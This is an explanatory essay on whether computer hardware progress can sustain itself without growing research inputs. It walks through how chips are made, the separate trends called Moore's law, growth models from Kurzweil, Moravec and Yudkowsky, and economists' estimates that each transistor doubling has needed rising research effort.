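# Can progress in computer hardware sustain itself, or does it depend on growing inputs?

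## What is hardware progress, and what would make it self-sustaining?

Computer hardware is the physical equipment that carries out computation. For more than half a century, its main building block has been the integrated circuit, or chip, which is a small piece of silicon that holds many electronic switches, called transistors, and the wiring between them. Hardware progress means getting more computation from each chip, dollar or unit of electricity. Between 1971, when Intel released its 4004 microprocessor, and 2020, the number of transistors on a single chip rose about 15-million-fold, according to Samuel K. Moore's article *The Node Is Nonsense* in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. That is one doubling roughly every two years.

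One explanation for this long run is that hardware progress drives further progress, because engineers use better computers to design better computers. Another is that the industry kept adding researchers and money, with each doubling taking more of both than the last. Both can be partly true, and how much each contributed affects what to expect if the supply of researchers and money stops growing.

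### From design to finished chip

A transistor is a switch with no moving parts. A voltage on one terminal controls whether current flows between two others. Designers wire a few transistors together into a logic gate, which computes a simple function. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. A processor contains enormous numbers of these gates.

Engineers at a chip designer such as Nvidia decide what a chip should do, write an abstract model of its logic, and then use specialised software to turn the model into a physical layout. This takes a year or longer for a leading AI chip, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the AI policy think tank IAPS. Stanford University's *Semiconductors* (2025) explains that design and manufacturing are such different kinds of work that only a few companies, including Intel, do both. Most designers are "fabless",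 which means they own no fabrication plant (or "fab") and send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to order. Nearly all of the world's AI chips come from one foundry, TSMC in Taiwan, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing.

The foundry works on wafers, thin discs of silicon that are 300 mm across for advanced chips. A machine shines ultraviolet light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating, and the pattern that remains controls where chemicals etch the material underneath. The foundry builds up the chip in layers over hundreds of steps, first the transistors and then the metal wiring above them. Each step treats the whole wafer, so the foundry makes trillions of transistors at once and charges by the wafer. Another plant usually cuts the wafer into separate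 chips, tests them and seals the good ones in protective packages. An AI chip's package also holds stacks of fast memory, which are its most expensive component. The yield is the share of chips without defects. A wafer with a low yield costs as much to process as one with a high yield but delivers fewer working transistors.

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, such as 28 nm, N3 or N2. The number in the name once referred to real lengths on the chip, chiefly the length of the transistor's gate (the part that controls the current). Engineers cut these lengths by about 30% with each node, which halves the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.5) and doubles the number that fit in a given space. In the mid-1990s the names began to diverge from the lengths. Transistors at the "130 nm" node had 70 nm gates, and those at Intel's "22 nm" node, in 2011, had 26 nm gates.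 The names are also hard to compare between companies. "2 nm" can refer to three different sets of dimensions at TSMC, Intel and Samsung, according to *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* in the trade publication All About Industries. Node names therefore show the order of one company's generations but are a poor measure of how much better each one is.

### Four trends that share the name "Moore's law"

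"Moore's law" can refer to the number of transistors on a chip, the cost of each transistor, the speed and energy use of each operation, or the computation that a dollar buys. These measures improved together for so long that people used one name for all of them, but they no longer move together.

**Transistors per chip.** Gordon Moore's original argument, in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), was about the cost of putting more components (transistors, resistors and so on) on one chip. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them. But beyond some point, larger circuits are defective so often that the cost per component rises again. Moore wrote that "there is a minimum cost at any given time", which in 1965 was reached at about 50 components per circuit. The number of components that minimized cost had been doubling every year.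 Moore expected it to keep doubling for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 by 1975, and the cost per component to fall by 90% in the first five years. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, this was a bold extrapolation from a line through five data points.

Ten years later Moore, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), split the roughly 65,000-fold growth in complexity since 1959 into its causes. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, which left a factor of about 100 for "device and circuit cleverness", such as wasting less of the surface on isolation and wiring. Moore thought this cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four, and therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. Flamm (2018), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, traces the popular figure of 18 months instead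 to memory chips, whose capacity quadrupled every three years from the mid-1970s.

**Cost per transistor.** Flamm, an economist, also gives the identity that connects density with cost:

cost per transistor = processing cost per unit area of good silicon × silicon area per transistor

Each node halved the area of a transistor. Processing cost per unit area rose only slowly over the long run, because the industry periodically moved to larger wafers, which are cheaper to process per unit area. The cost of a transistor therefore fell by about half with each node. That is a decline of 21% a year with a new node every three years, and almost 30% a year with a new node every two years, the pace from the mid-1990s. The decline would stop if processing cost per unit area doubled with each node, because a chip of the same size would then hold twice as many transistors but cost twice as much. Flamm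 already saw the decline slowing by 2018.

**Speed and energy per operation.** For three decades smaller transistors were also faster and used proportionally less power, a relationship known as Dennard scaling. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) showed that if engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor κ, and lower its voltage by the same factor, it switches κ times faster and draws κ² times less power. Since κ² times as many transistors then fit in the same area, each square millimetre gives off as much heat as before. With the usual κ of 1.4, each new generation of manufacturing technology, or node, offered twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, for the same total power. These gains depended on engineers continuing to lower voltages, including the threshold voltage at which a transistor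 turns on. A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current, and the leakage grows about tenfold for every 100 millivolts taken off the threshold. The 1974 paper noted that shrinking the transistor would not change this relationship. Leakage hardly mattered while thresholds stood near 800 millivolts, but by the 90 nm node it was adding noticeably to chips' power use, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), and engineers almost stopped lowering voltages. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) described the stall as it happened and called power "the number one problem in modern chip design".

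Designers could still put more transistors on a chip after that, but they could no longer run all of them faster without overheating it. Single-processor performance had grown by more than 50% a year for 16 years, but that growth slowed sharply in the early 2000s. Manufacturers turned to chips with several processors working in parallel, which help only when a task can be split into parts. Energy efficiency has kept improving, though more slowly. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's B200 chip of 2024 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as its A100 of 2020. Full Dennard scaling would have cut the energy needed to switch a transistor by almost the same factor in a single node.

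**Price-performance** is the computation per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar of hardware buys. Epoch AI measures it for AI chips by dividing the total computing performance of all the chips sold in a quarter by the inflation-adjusted amount buyers spent on them. Chips can become much more expensive while computation becomes cheaper. Nvidia's leading AI chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but the later chip performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar. That gain was faster than the trend across generations, in which performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. Because price-performance also depends on factors such as how designers arrange transistors, how precise the arithmetic is and how much profit the seller takes, it can keep rising for some time after transistors stop getting cheaper.

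### Better chips and more chips

None of the four trends measures the world's total computing power, which can grow because chips improve or because factories make more of them. For example, the computing power of Google's TPUs, a type of AI chip, shipped through the chip company Broadcom doubled from the second to the third quarter of 2026, while the number of chips rose by about 65%, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). The average chip was only about a fifth more powerful, so most of the increase came from shipping more chips.

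Growth over longer periods also relies on buying more chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, a dollar buys about 32% more computation each year, so spending on chips must nearly double each year to account for the rest. Training large AI models also relies on quantity. According to Epoch AI estimates reported by IAPS, about 40% of the growth in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, came from using more chips, about 27% from better chips and about 33% from longer training runs.

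Making twice as many chips of the same kind takes roughly twice the silicon, electricity and money. A better design or manufacturing process is expensive to develop, but engineers can then apply it to every later wafer. Total computing power can grow either way, so its rapid growth is weak evidence that the technology is improving rapidly, and even weaker evidence that it could keep improving without more investment.

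### Growth that needs no growing help

Chip-making contains a feedback loop, meaning that its output today becomes one of its inputs tomorrow. Flamm calls it "a self-reinforcing dynamical process", in which cheaper computers made the modelling and engineering behind the next chips cheaper too. In 1965, Moore speculated that automated design procedures might turn a logic diagram into a working circuit with no special engineering. But he wrote in the same paper that to reduce defects, "Only the engineering effort is needed", and somebody has to supply that effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite evidence that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, stable growth has required ever more research effort.

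People agree that the loop exists but disagree about whether hardware would keep improving by the same percentage each year if outside inputs stopped growing. Outside inputs are those the loop doesn't produce itself, such as human researchers and investors' money. A technology that gains the same absolute amount every year is still improving, but its percentage growth rate is falling.

Growth is *self-sustaining* if its rate does not fall when outside inputs are held fixed. If the rate rises under that condition, the growth is a *self-sustaining acceleration*. Cunningham and colleagues call the boundary case, in which the rate stays exactly constant, a "knife-edge", because any change in the strength of the feedback loop makes growth slow down or speed up. They add that an acceleration need not last, because the loop can weaken as it runs.

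A feedback loop is not enough to make growth self-sustaining, as a savings account shows. Interest is added to the balance and then earns interest itself, which is a feedback loop. Suppose that an account starts with $1,000 and receives no deposits. If the bank pays 10% a year on any balance, growth is self-sustaining. If it pays a higher rate on larger balances, growth accelerates. But if it pays 10% on $1,000, 5% on $2,000 and 2.5% on $4,000, the interest is still added to the balance but stays at $100 a year, so the growth rate halves each time the balance doubles. To keep the balance growing at 10%, the saver must add increasing amounts of outside money: $100 a year when the balance is $2,000, $300 when it is $4,000 and $700 when it is $8,000.

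Fifty years of steady doubling in hardware could come from a loop that sustains itself or from a weak loop with rapidly growing outside inputs, just as the same yearly balances could come from a savings account that pays a steady 10% or from one that the saver keeps topping up. To tell which explanation is right, we have to measure the inputs as well as the output, and know how quickly further improvement gets harder as the technology advances. In economists' equations, that last quantity determines whether progress can sustain itself.

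Whether hardware progress is self-sustaining also depends on where one draws the boundary of the loop. Human chip designers are an outside input today. If AI systems running on the chips did the designers' work, that part of the research effort would move inside the loop and could grow along with the hardware. Money also moves inside when chip sales pay for the next round of research. Neither change would be enough by itself to make progress self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues make this point about AI research. Even full automation may not lead to runaway improvement if new ideas become harder to find or some other input holds the process back, although some writers have assumed that it must.

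## When does a feedback loop keep hardware improving by itself?

The feedback loop in chip-making keeps hardware improving at a steady rate only if each improvement adds enough research effort to make up for the next one being harder. Since the 1990s several writers have put this loop into equations, and their results range from steady exponential growth to infinite computing speed within four years. The equations are nearly the same, and the results differ because the writers made different, often unstated, assumptions about how fast research gets harder and how much of it computers do.

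### A steady loop with a growing budget

The futurist Ray Kurzweil set out one of the simplest versions in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to the book *The Singularity Is Near*. It has two main quantities. V is the computing speed that a given amount of money buys, and W is the world's knowledge about how to build computers. Speed is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to speed:

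V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. A quantity that grows in proportion to itself grows exponentially, so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), and V grows at the same rate. The growth is self-sustaining because its rate stays constant without any outside input.

Kurzweil wanted a model that did, because the data in the book showed the growth rate itself rising. Computing power had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle of it, and every year by 2005. The appendix therefore adds a third quantity, N, for the resources that society devotes to computation. N grows exponentially, and knowledge now grows in proportion to resources and speed multiplied together:

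N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t) · W

Dividing both sides by W shows that the growth rate of knowledge is c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which itself rises exponentially. Integrating gives

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) · e^(c₄t)]

This is double exponential growth, meaning the growth rate itself grows exponentially. If N doubles every ten years, the growth rate does too, so a doubling time of two years falls to one year after a decade.

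All the acceleration in this model comes from N. If N stays fixed, the growth rate is constant and the model returns to the plain exponential. N depends only on the date. Kurzweil writes that technology drives economic growth, but no equation links N to V or W.

Adding that link would have changed the result completely. The appendix shows that if dW/dt = W^a, with a even slightly above 1, W becomes infinite at a finite time. If the budget N grew in proportion to V^0.1, a would be 1.1. The model avoids infinity only because its budget grows on a fixed schedule, however good computers become. Kurzweil rejected models that reach infinity, arguing that matter and energy appear to be finite and that past trends fit a double exponential better.

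The appendix also reaches a double exponential without outside spending by adding a term for a network effect: dW/dt = W + W ln W. The growth rate is then 1 + ln W, which rises as knowledge accumulates. Kurzweil supports the extra term by analogy with networks such as the Internet, whose value he takes to be proportional to n log n for n users, and by the fit to the same historical data. More recent data fit less well. Epoch AI finds a doubling time of about 2.5 years for AI chips, which are only one kind of hardware, but a double exponential would by now have brought the doubling time well below one year.

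### How a loop can reach infinity

A few years earlier the roboticist Hans Moravec had derived a far more dramatic result by changing the link between knowledge and speed. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. The writer Vernor Vinge had borrowed the word for the upheaval that smarter-than-human machines would bring. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that

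V = e^W

In Moravec's model, each new piece of knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor, whereas in Kurzweil's it adds the same amount. Moravec had in mind independent innovations whose gains multiply. A better algorithm might halve the computation a task needs, a better processor layout might double the computation from a given number of logic gates, and a better circuit technology might double the number of gates in a given space. Together they would make the computer eight times as effective.

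While a constant number of humans do the research without help, knowledge grows at a steady rate. With dW/dt = 1, W = t and V = e^t, which Moravec calls "a regular Moore's law". Now let computers do all the research, at a rate proportional to their speed:

dW/dt = V = e^W

Moving e^W to the other side gives e^(−W) dW = dt, which integrates to −e^(−W) = t, and therefore

V = −1/t

Speed rises from 0.1 at time t = −10 to 1 at t = −1 and 10 at t = −0.1, and it becomes infinite at t = 0. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. In the version Moravec considered most realistic, humans keep working at a steady pace and computers add to their work, so dW/dt = 1 + V. Growth then looks like an ordinary exponential for a long time, while humans do most of the work, but speed still becomes infinite at a finite time.

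Moravec thought that V = e^W was "surely too optimistic". New knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect, and searching a growing stock of knowledge may take more computation. He therefore tried weaker relationships between V and W. With V = W, growth is only exponential, as in Kurzweil's first model. With V = W², it again reaches infinity in finite time. Moravec got W² by assuming that both the power of each computer and the number of computers grow in line with knowledge. But increasing the number of computers also requires factories and buyers, which the note does not model.

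Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, worked out what happens between the two cases. If x starts at 1 and dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), the solution is

x = (n / (n − t))^n

which becomes infinite at t = n. An exponent of 2 corresponds to n = 1, an exponent of 1.1 to n = 10, and an exponent of 1.01 to n = 100. To put this in years, suppose that computing speed starts out growing at a rate that would double it every two years. It then becomes infinite after about 3 years with an exponent of 2, after 29 years with 1.1, and after almost 290 years with 1.01. Only at exactly 1 does the infinity disappear. No real technology reaches infinity, and with an exponent of 1.01 physical limits would probably stop the growth long before it looked unusual. An exponent above 1 therefore says little by itself about when, or whether, anyone would notice an acceleration.

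### Researchers who run on their own chips

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar argument on a mailing list in 1996, in terms of doubling times. The reply by the economist Robin Hanson, Hanson (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, quotes its main steps. Computer power doubles every two years. The researchers who achieve this are human, so it also doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning years as the researchers experience them. Now replace the humans with equally able programs that run on the chips they design. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, and fit their next two subjective years of work into one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three, and the total is

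2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, repeats the calculation with a first doubling of 18 months, so that computing speed becomes infinite after 36 months, and notes that this matches Moravec's model. By then he treated the numbers as an illustration and accepted that growth might reach physical limits without ever following this curve. He kept the qualitative claim that if human engineers thinking at a constant speed can produce Moore's law, engineers whose thinking speeds up with their chips should produce faster progress.

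Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, argues that the feedback loop is much weaker when engineers use computers than it would be if they ran on them. He guessed that if Intel's engineers had to work with computers from 1998, the doubling time would rise from 18 months to about 19. If they instead had computers from 2018 that they could use but not study, it would fall to about 17. But if the engineers were programs, chips from six doublings in the future would make them work 64 times as fast.

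A commenter on the essay objected that nobody could design or simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines together, and that this would still cost only a tiny part of its spending. Neither gave figures, so both were guessing at the size of the effect.

The stronger loop also depends on Yudkowsky's assumptions that everyone else, including customers and investors, lives on the chips and that robots and sensors speed up along with the researchers. Otherwise, a researcher who thinks 64 times as fast would spend most of the time waiting for experiments. Yudkowsky says that if such a physical step sets the pace, the calculation should use the rate at which sensors and manipulators improve.

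### What the history of Moore's law can show

Hanson raised two objections to the 1996 argument. The first was that computer power is not the same as smartness, and the second was that somebody would have to show that computer power doubles every two subjective years. William Kitchen (1996), replying in the same thread, thought the first objection did not matter because faster hardware would be enough once programs matched human intelligence. The second was harder to answer. Kitchen pointed out that chip designers already relied on simulators, layout tools and automatic design checks, all of which improve as computers do, and that the number of designers had grown considerably over several decades.

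This undermines the first step of the argument. If the workforce and its tools were both growing while computer power doubled every two years, a fixed team with fixed tools would have needed longer and longer for each doubling. Two calendar years of the industry's progress would then not be equivalent to two subjective years of one team's work. Kitchen expected the doubling time to stay constant, though perhaps shorter, once intelligent machines did the work. That does not follow either, because how the doubling time changes depends on whether the machines add effort faster than the work gets harder.

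In the comments on the 2008 essay, Hanson made the more general point that growth factors can encourage one another in a loop without growth accelerating. Hanson added that the model of engineers on chips "leaves out the usual items in even the simplest standard growth models". Yudkowsky agreed that closing a loop does not guarantee an explosion. If returns are weak enough, the process can even be slower with the loop than without it.

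By 2013 Yudkowsky was taking into account that Intel had put exponentially more researcher-hours and money into each generation of processors. But computing power had grown faster than those investments, which he illustrates with the researcher Carl Shulman's remark that Intel does not employ 343 million people. This counts against the most pessimistic view, that exponentially growing investment produces only linear gains. It does not show that the gains would have continued with constant investment.

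Like the yearly balances of the savings account, the curve of chip performance doesn't show how much of the growth came from the loop and how much from added inputs. Yudkowsky adds in a footnote that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to deliver the pace the industry expected. If so, Moore's law was steady because companies spent what was needed to stay on schedule, and we can infer little from it about how steadily the problems got harder.

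Yudkowsky also recounts asking Kurzweil, in 2001, why a chart of Moore's law continued on the same line past the point where machines would be a billion times as powerful as a human brain. He expected such machines to do the research faster. Kurzweil suggested off the cuff that the difficulty of improving chips might rise at the same rate as the machines' ability to solve problems. Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect this coincidence, and thought it especially unlikely that chips would suddenly become much harder to improve just as AI systems took over the research.

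Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky about which evidence to trust, preferring an "outside view", which forecasts from similar past cases instead of from a detailed story about the present one. In a 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson based his forecast on four earlier jumps in growth: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He thought they suggested that another jump could come within a century, after which growth would be far faster but steady, with output doubling every week to month. Hanson also warned against explaining the distant future with new abstractions that had not yet proved useful on familiar problems. That objection could apply to quantities such as "difficulty" and "knowledge".

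Yudkowsky answered with the Lucas critique, economist Robert Lucas's argument that a statistical pattern can break down when the conditions behind it change. Lucas's example was the trade-off between inflation and unemployment, which shifted once the US central bank tried to exploit it. Moore's law describes a period when human brains did the research, so it may not hold if that changes. Yudkowsky added that people who take the outside view keep choosing different past cases and getting different answers. Kurzweil, for example, chose Moore's law.

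Both warnings have merit, but researchers can estimate "difficulty" rather than guess it. If they measure how fast a technology improved and how fast research inputs grew over the same period, they can calculate how quickly further improvements got harder. Yudkowsky's point still applies to how they use that estimate, because the work might get harder at a different rate once machines do it.

### A test for any loop

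Economists use an equation for this purpose that Cunningham and colleagues take from Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation:

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, such as computation per dollar, and R is the quantity of research inputs. The exponent λ describes how much faster the work goes with more research. If λ = 1, twice the research gives twice the progress. If λ = 0.5, it gives only 1.4 times the progress, perhaps because the additional teams duplicate one another's work. Yudkowsky's argument that speeding up one researcher is better than adding a second is an argument that λ is higher for speed than for numbers. The exponent β describes diminishing returns, or how fast improvement gets harder as the technology advances. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

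g = (dA/dt)/A = R^λ / A^β

If R stays fixed, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. A feedback loop counteracts this by raising R as A rises. Let research inputs grow as a power of the technology, R = A^φ, with outside inputs fixed. A 1% improvement in technology then adds about φ% to research inputs. Putting this into the growth rate gives

g = A^(λφ) / A^β = A^(λφ − β)

The sign of the exponent decides what happens as A rises:

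- If λφ < β, the growth rate falls.
- If λφ = β, the growth rate stays constant and the growth is self-sustaining.
- If λφ > β, the growth rate rises, which is a self-sustaining acceleration.

Suppose, for example, that λ = 1 and β = 0.2, which is roughly what economists have measured for chips, and that the first doubling takes two years.

| φ | Growth rate after each doubling | Second doubling takes | Sixth doubling takes |
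|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no loop) | falls by 13% | 2.3 years | 4 years |
| 0.2 | stays constant | 2 years | 2 years |
| 1 | rises 1.7-fold | 1.1 years | 1.5 months |

With no loop, the growth rate halves after five doublings, since 2^(−0.2 × 5) = ½. At φ = 1, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.8, or about 1.7, and all the doublings together take 4.7 years. That is close to Yudkowsky's four years, because a β of 0.2 slows this loop only a little.

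There is a second way to read the test. On a steady growth path g does not change, so the growth of R^λ must exactly offset the growth of A^β. This means that λ times the growth rate of research equals β times the growth rate of technology, and therefore

r = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of R) = λ/β

The return to research, r = λ/β, is the number of doublings of technology that one doubling of research inputs produces. One doubling of technology raises research inputs by φ doublings, which then produce rφ further doublings of technology. Growth accelerates if rφ > 1, or equivalently if λφ > β. In the example, r is 5, so the loop sustains itself if φ is at least 0.2.

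Yudkowsky's guess about Intel can be used to estimate φ for the period when engineers merely used computers. Ten years at one doubling every 18 months makes computers about 100 times as powerful, and he guessed that this would shorten the doubling time from 18 months to 17, a gain in pace of about 6%. Since 100^0.012 is about 1.06, λφ would be about 0.012. That is far below 0.2, so the loop would make up for only about a sixteenth of the rising difficulty. For the loop to sustain growth by itself, a hundredfold improvement in computers would have to make the same engineers 2.5 times as productive (100^0.2), cutting the doubling time from 18 months to about 7. The commenter who thought that 1998 computers would bring chip design to a halt may have been right that the guess was too low, but λφ would have to be about 16 times as large to change the conclusion.

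Company accounts could give a better estimate of the feedback loop's strength than a guess. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a firm chooses its research inputs to minimise costs, a 1% increase in any input raises research effort by about s%, where s is that input's share of research spending. If a chip company spends a tenth of its research budget on computing, doubling the computation it gets for that money would raise research effort by about 7% (2^0.1 ≈ 1.07), which corresponds to a φ of 0.1. This estimate holds only for one moment, because the share can change as computers get cheaper or become able to do new tasks.

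### The assumptions inside the classic models

The test lets us compare the earlier models directly, taking computing speed V as the technology A. All of them assume that λ = 1.

When computers do all the research in Kurzweil's model, R = V and φ = 1. A unit of research adds the same absolute amount of speed however fast computers already are, so dV/dt is proportional to R alone. In the research equation, this means 1 − β = 0, or β = 1. Returns diminish steeply, since with a fixed research effort every doubling of speed would halve the growth rate. Growth stays steady only because φ is also exactly 1. Kurzweil suggested the same coincidence to Yudkowsky in 2001, with the work getting harder exactly as fast as the machines get better at it.

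Moravec's V = e^W gives dV/dt = V · dW/dt, which is V times the research effort. The exponent on V is 1, so 1 − β = 1 and β = 0. This means improvement never gets harder, and any positive φ produces acceleration. Yudkowsky's engineers running on chips follow the same equation, with subjective time in place of knowledge. Moravec's weaker link, V = W^k, gives β = 1/k, which explains why the infinity appears between V = W (β = 1) and V = W² (β = 0.5).

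| Model | β | φ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, basic loop | 1 | 1 | Steady exponential |
| Kurzweil, with growing outside spending | 1 | 1 | Double exponential, driven by the spending |
| Moravec, fixed number of humans | 0 | 0 | Steady exponential |
| Moravec, V = W², computers do the research | 0.5 | 1 | Infinite in finite time |
| Moravec, V = e^W, computers do the research | 0 | 1 | Infinite in finite time |
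| Yudkowsky, researchers run on their own chips | 0 | 1 | Infinite in finite time |

History suggests that β lies between 0 and 1. Humans have done nearly all the research so far, so φ has been close to zero. If β were 0, Moore's law would have continued with a constant research effort, but that effort grew. If β and λ were both 1, research inputs would have had to grow as fast as computing power, and the Intel evidence that Yudkowsky cites shows that they grew more slowly. If β does lie between 0 and 1, Kurzweil's loop overstates how fast chips get harder to improve, and the other loops leave this out.

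If φ equals 1, the loop accelerates for any β below 1. Moravec and Yudkowsky were wrong about β, but correcting it only delays their result. The assumption that φ = 1 matters far more. It requires the whole research effort, including test wafers, laboratory equipment and the time experiments take, to grow in proportion to computing power while no outside input grows.

In Moravec's mixed model, research effort is 1 + V, so φ equals V/(1 + V), the share of research that computers do. φ therefore rises as computers take over. With β = 0, even a tiny share accelerates growth. With β = 0.2, growth slows until computers do a fifth of the research, then accelerates. These results depend on humans and computers being interchangeable, so that enough of one can always replace the other.

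### Loops with several links

In practice, a better chip leads to more chip research through several steps, and sometimes by more than one path. Cunningham and colleagues give a general rule for such cases, based on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1% change in one input, with the other inputs fixed. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along its links, and the strengths of separate loops add up. The total is the elasticity of the rate of improvement, dA/dt, with respect to A. Growth accelerates if this total is above 1, is exponential if it is exactly 1, and slows if it is below 1.

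The research equation has two feedback loops. Existing technology affects further improvement directly, with a strength of 1 − β, and through research inputs, with a strength of λφ. The condition 1 − β + λφ > 1 simplifies to λφ > β.

Suppose chips become 1% better per dollar. On a fixed budget, research teams can then buy 1% more computing, which is an elasticity of 1. If 1% more computing raises research effort by 0.3%, and 1% more research effort raises the rate of improvement by 1%, the loop's strength is 1 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. With β = 0.2, the direct effect is 0.8, the total is 1.1, and the growth rate rises by about 7% with every doubling. Because the elasticities are multiplied, one weak link weakens the whole loop. If the middle elasticity is only 0.1, the total is 0.9 and the growth rate falls by about 7% with every doubling.

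Two feedback loops that are each too weak to accelerate growth can do so together, because their strengths add. In the case with a total of 0.9, suppose that better chips also raise sales and that the extra revenue pays for more research, with a combined strength of 0.15. The total becomes 1.05, and growth accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues include economic loops like this one. Money often builds up a stock, such as a fleet of computers, which then affects research for years. Simple addition no longer works when there are several stocks, so Cunningham and colleagues use a more general condition from Davidson and co-authors, whose model covers several research sectors at once.

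*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models AI algorithms and leaves hardware for future work. Its rough calibration finds that the feedback loops in AI algorithms are still too weak to accelerate by themselves. The rule also applies to hardware, because it only concerns how percentage changes in one quantity affect the next. The paper distinguishes self-sustaining acceleration from an intelligence explosion, in which AI capabilities become infinite in finite time. If the total elasticity stays at a constant value above 1, acceleration leads to an explosion, as in Moravec's equations. But in Kurzweil's network model, the total elasticity is 1 + 1/(1 + ln W), which approaches 1 as knowledge W grows, so growth accelerates forever without knowledge becoming infinite in finite time.

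Elasticities can also fall below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. A component may approach a natural ceiling, or progress may depend on a second component that AI does not improve. A process that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can only double once more. The second problem could arise in chip research if some tasks still need people. Suppose every project has a computer part followed by a human part, and the two take equally long at first. Doubling the computers' speed then cuts the total time by a quarter, and φ is 0.5, well above the 0.2 that the loop needs. Once the computer part is four times as fast as the human part, φ has fallen to 0.2 and growth stops accelerating. At nine times as fast, φ is 0.1, most of each project is spent waiting for people, and the growth rate falls with every further improvement in the chips.

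## How much extra research has Moore's law needed?

Each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by comparing the pace of Moore's law with the research budgets of the companies behind it. Their figure implies a β of about 0.2 and a return to research, r, of about 5, so one doubling of research inputs produced about five doublings of the number of transistors. Both estimates depend on which companies are included, and even more on how progress is defined.

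### From company budgets to researchers

For output, the economists assume that the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 onwards. They express this as steady growth of 35% a year, a continuously compounded rate that equals a 41% rise from one year to the next. They often call the number of transistors on a chip "density", although it also rises when chips get larger.

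*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* measures the inputs by adding up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment from around the world. The paper's 2017 working version lists Intel, Samsung, Texas Instruments and Motorola among them, along with pioneers that later declined, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. Leaving out those pioneers would have understated early research and overstated its later growth. Intel, for example, accounted for only 0.4% of the total in 1971.

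They then divided each year's spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired, which they call the effective number of researchers. If a company's budget and salaries both double, it can hire no more people than before. Dividing by an ordinary price index would show an increase in research in that case, because salaries rise faster than prices over the long run. The budgets also pay for equipment and materials, but Bloom and colleagues show that dividing by wages still gives a valid test of whether a constant number of people could keep growth going.

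When computers get cheaper, a research team gets more computing for the same money, but its measured input stays the same. Under this method, the extra computing shows up as higher productivity per effective researcher. The figures therefore already include whatever help better computers gave to chip designers, and the effort behind each doubling still rose 18-fold. A β of 0.2 describes the rising difficulty that remained after this help. If the feedback loop through better tools had been strong enough to sustain Moore's law, measured productivity would not have fallen.

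### Why r is about 5

Research productivity in this study is the growth rate of transistors per chip divided by the effective number of researchers. Since growth was steady while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, productivity fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. If productivity had stayed constant, 18 times as many researchers would have produced 18 times the growth rate, and the number of transistors per chip would have been doubling every 40 days by 2014.

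The return to research comes from counting doublings over the 43 years from 1971 to 2014:

research inputs: log₂ 18 ≈ 4.2 doublings

transistors per chip: 43 / 2 = 21.5 doublings

r = 21.5 / 4.2 ≈ 5

If λ = 1, then β = 1/r ≈ 0.2. Bloom and colleagues also tried λ = 0.75, which allows for some duplicated work. Research productivity then falls by 5.1% a year instead of 6.8%, and β is about 0.15. r is 5 in both cases because it is the ratio of two observed growth rates.

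### If research had stayed at its 1971 level

These numbers allow a rough calculation of what would have happened without the added research. Set A, the number of transistors per chip, to 1 in 1971 and let it start out growing at 35% a year. With β = 0.2, λ = 1 and constant research, the research equation has the solution

A^0.2 = 1 + 0.2 × 0.35 × t

After 43 years the right-hand side is 4.0, so A = 4.0⁵, or about 1,000. Research actually grew, and A reached e^(0.35 × 43), or about 3.4 million. Without that growth in research, chips in 2014 would have had roughly as many transistors as real chips had in the early 1990s. The growth rate of A would have fallen from 35% to 9% a year, and its doubling time lengthened from two years to eight.

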